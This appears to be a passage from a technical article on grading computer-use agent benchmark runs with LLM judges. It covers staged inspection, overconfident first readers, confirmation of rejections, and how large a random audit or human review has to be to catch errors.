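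A judge can also work cheaply from a list of changes to the environment. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark with 480 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash grades one criterion at a time from the task, the agent's output and a log of what the agent changed. It doesn't read the transcript or use tools, which helps keep down the cost of about 125,000 grades.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests cutting repeated or outdated material from transcripts so the judge has less to read. But a shortened transcript may omit the one step that shows a run failed.

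### When the first reader is confidently wrong

Staging relies on the first reader identifying the uncertain runs. Suppose it treats the database's acceptance message as proof of success and gives each of the 300 ambiguous invoice runs a 99% chance of success, when the true rate is 80%. That is above the 97.6% limit, so the system inspects none of them. If it also gives the other 700 runs 99%, the bill before any audit falls from $66 to $30. But all 60 failures pass, at a loss of $300.

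A stronger inspecting judge wouldn't help, because it never receives these runs. Lowering the limit might not help either, since a reader can be as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its correct ones. It is safer, as with VAGEN, to require an inspection whenever the task calls for a saved result, however confident the first reader is.

Confident rejections cause a similar problem, particularly if the system inspects only the runs it is about to pass. On the 1,019 recordings in Sun and colleagues' full test set, the first reader failed 625 runs, 101 of which had succeeded according to human labels. VeriCUA then searched the recordings and confirmed 179 of the rejections, 13 of them wrongly. Keeping only the confirmed rejections cut the share of wrong ones from 16% to 7%, but left 446 runs to settle another way. On recorded web tasks, the second check confirmed 17 of the first reader's 50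 wrong rejections, so a second judge using the same recording can repeat the first one's mistake.

The random audit is the protection against errors that nobody anticipated. In the invoice example, the overconfident reader passes 650 runs, of which 60, or 9.2%, had failed. An audit of 5% of the passed runs covers about 33, and its chance of including at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.092)³³ ≈ 96%

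If only 6 of the 650 had failed, the chance would be about 26%. If an audit of m runs finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/m, with 95% confidence. An audit of 33 runs therefore can't rule out a 9% error rate, and ruling out 1% takes about 300 runs. The developer should sample passed and failed runs separately, because the two errors have different rates and consequences.

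The auditor also needs evidence that the first reader lacked, such as the database row. Human review is slower, but it can catch errors that both judges share. For *AgentHorizon*, people took an average of 15 minutes to check whether a recording failed its swapped instruction, so 33 such checks would take about 8 hours. Labelling every step takes much longer, and annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task doing so.
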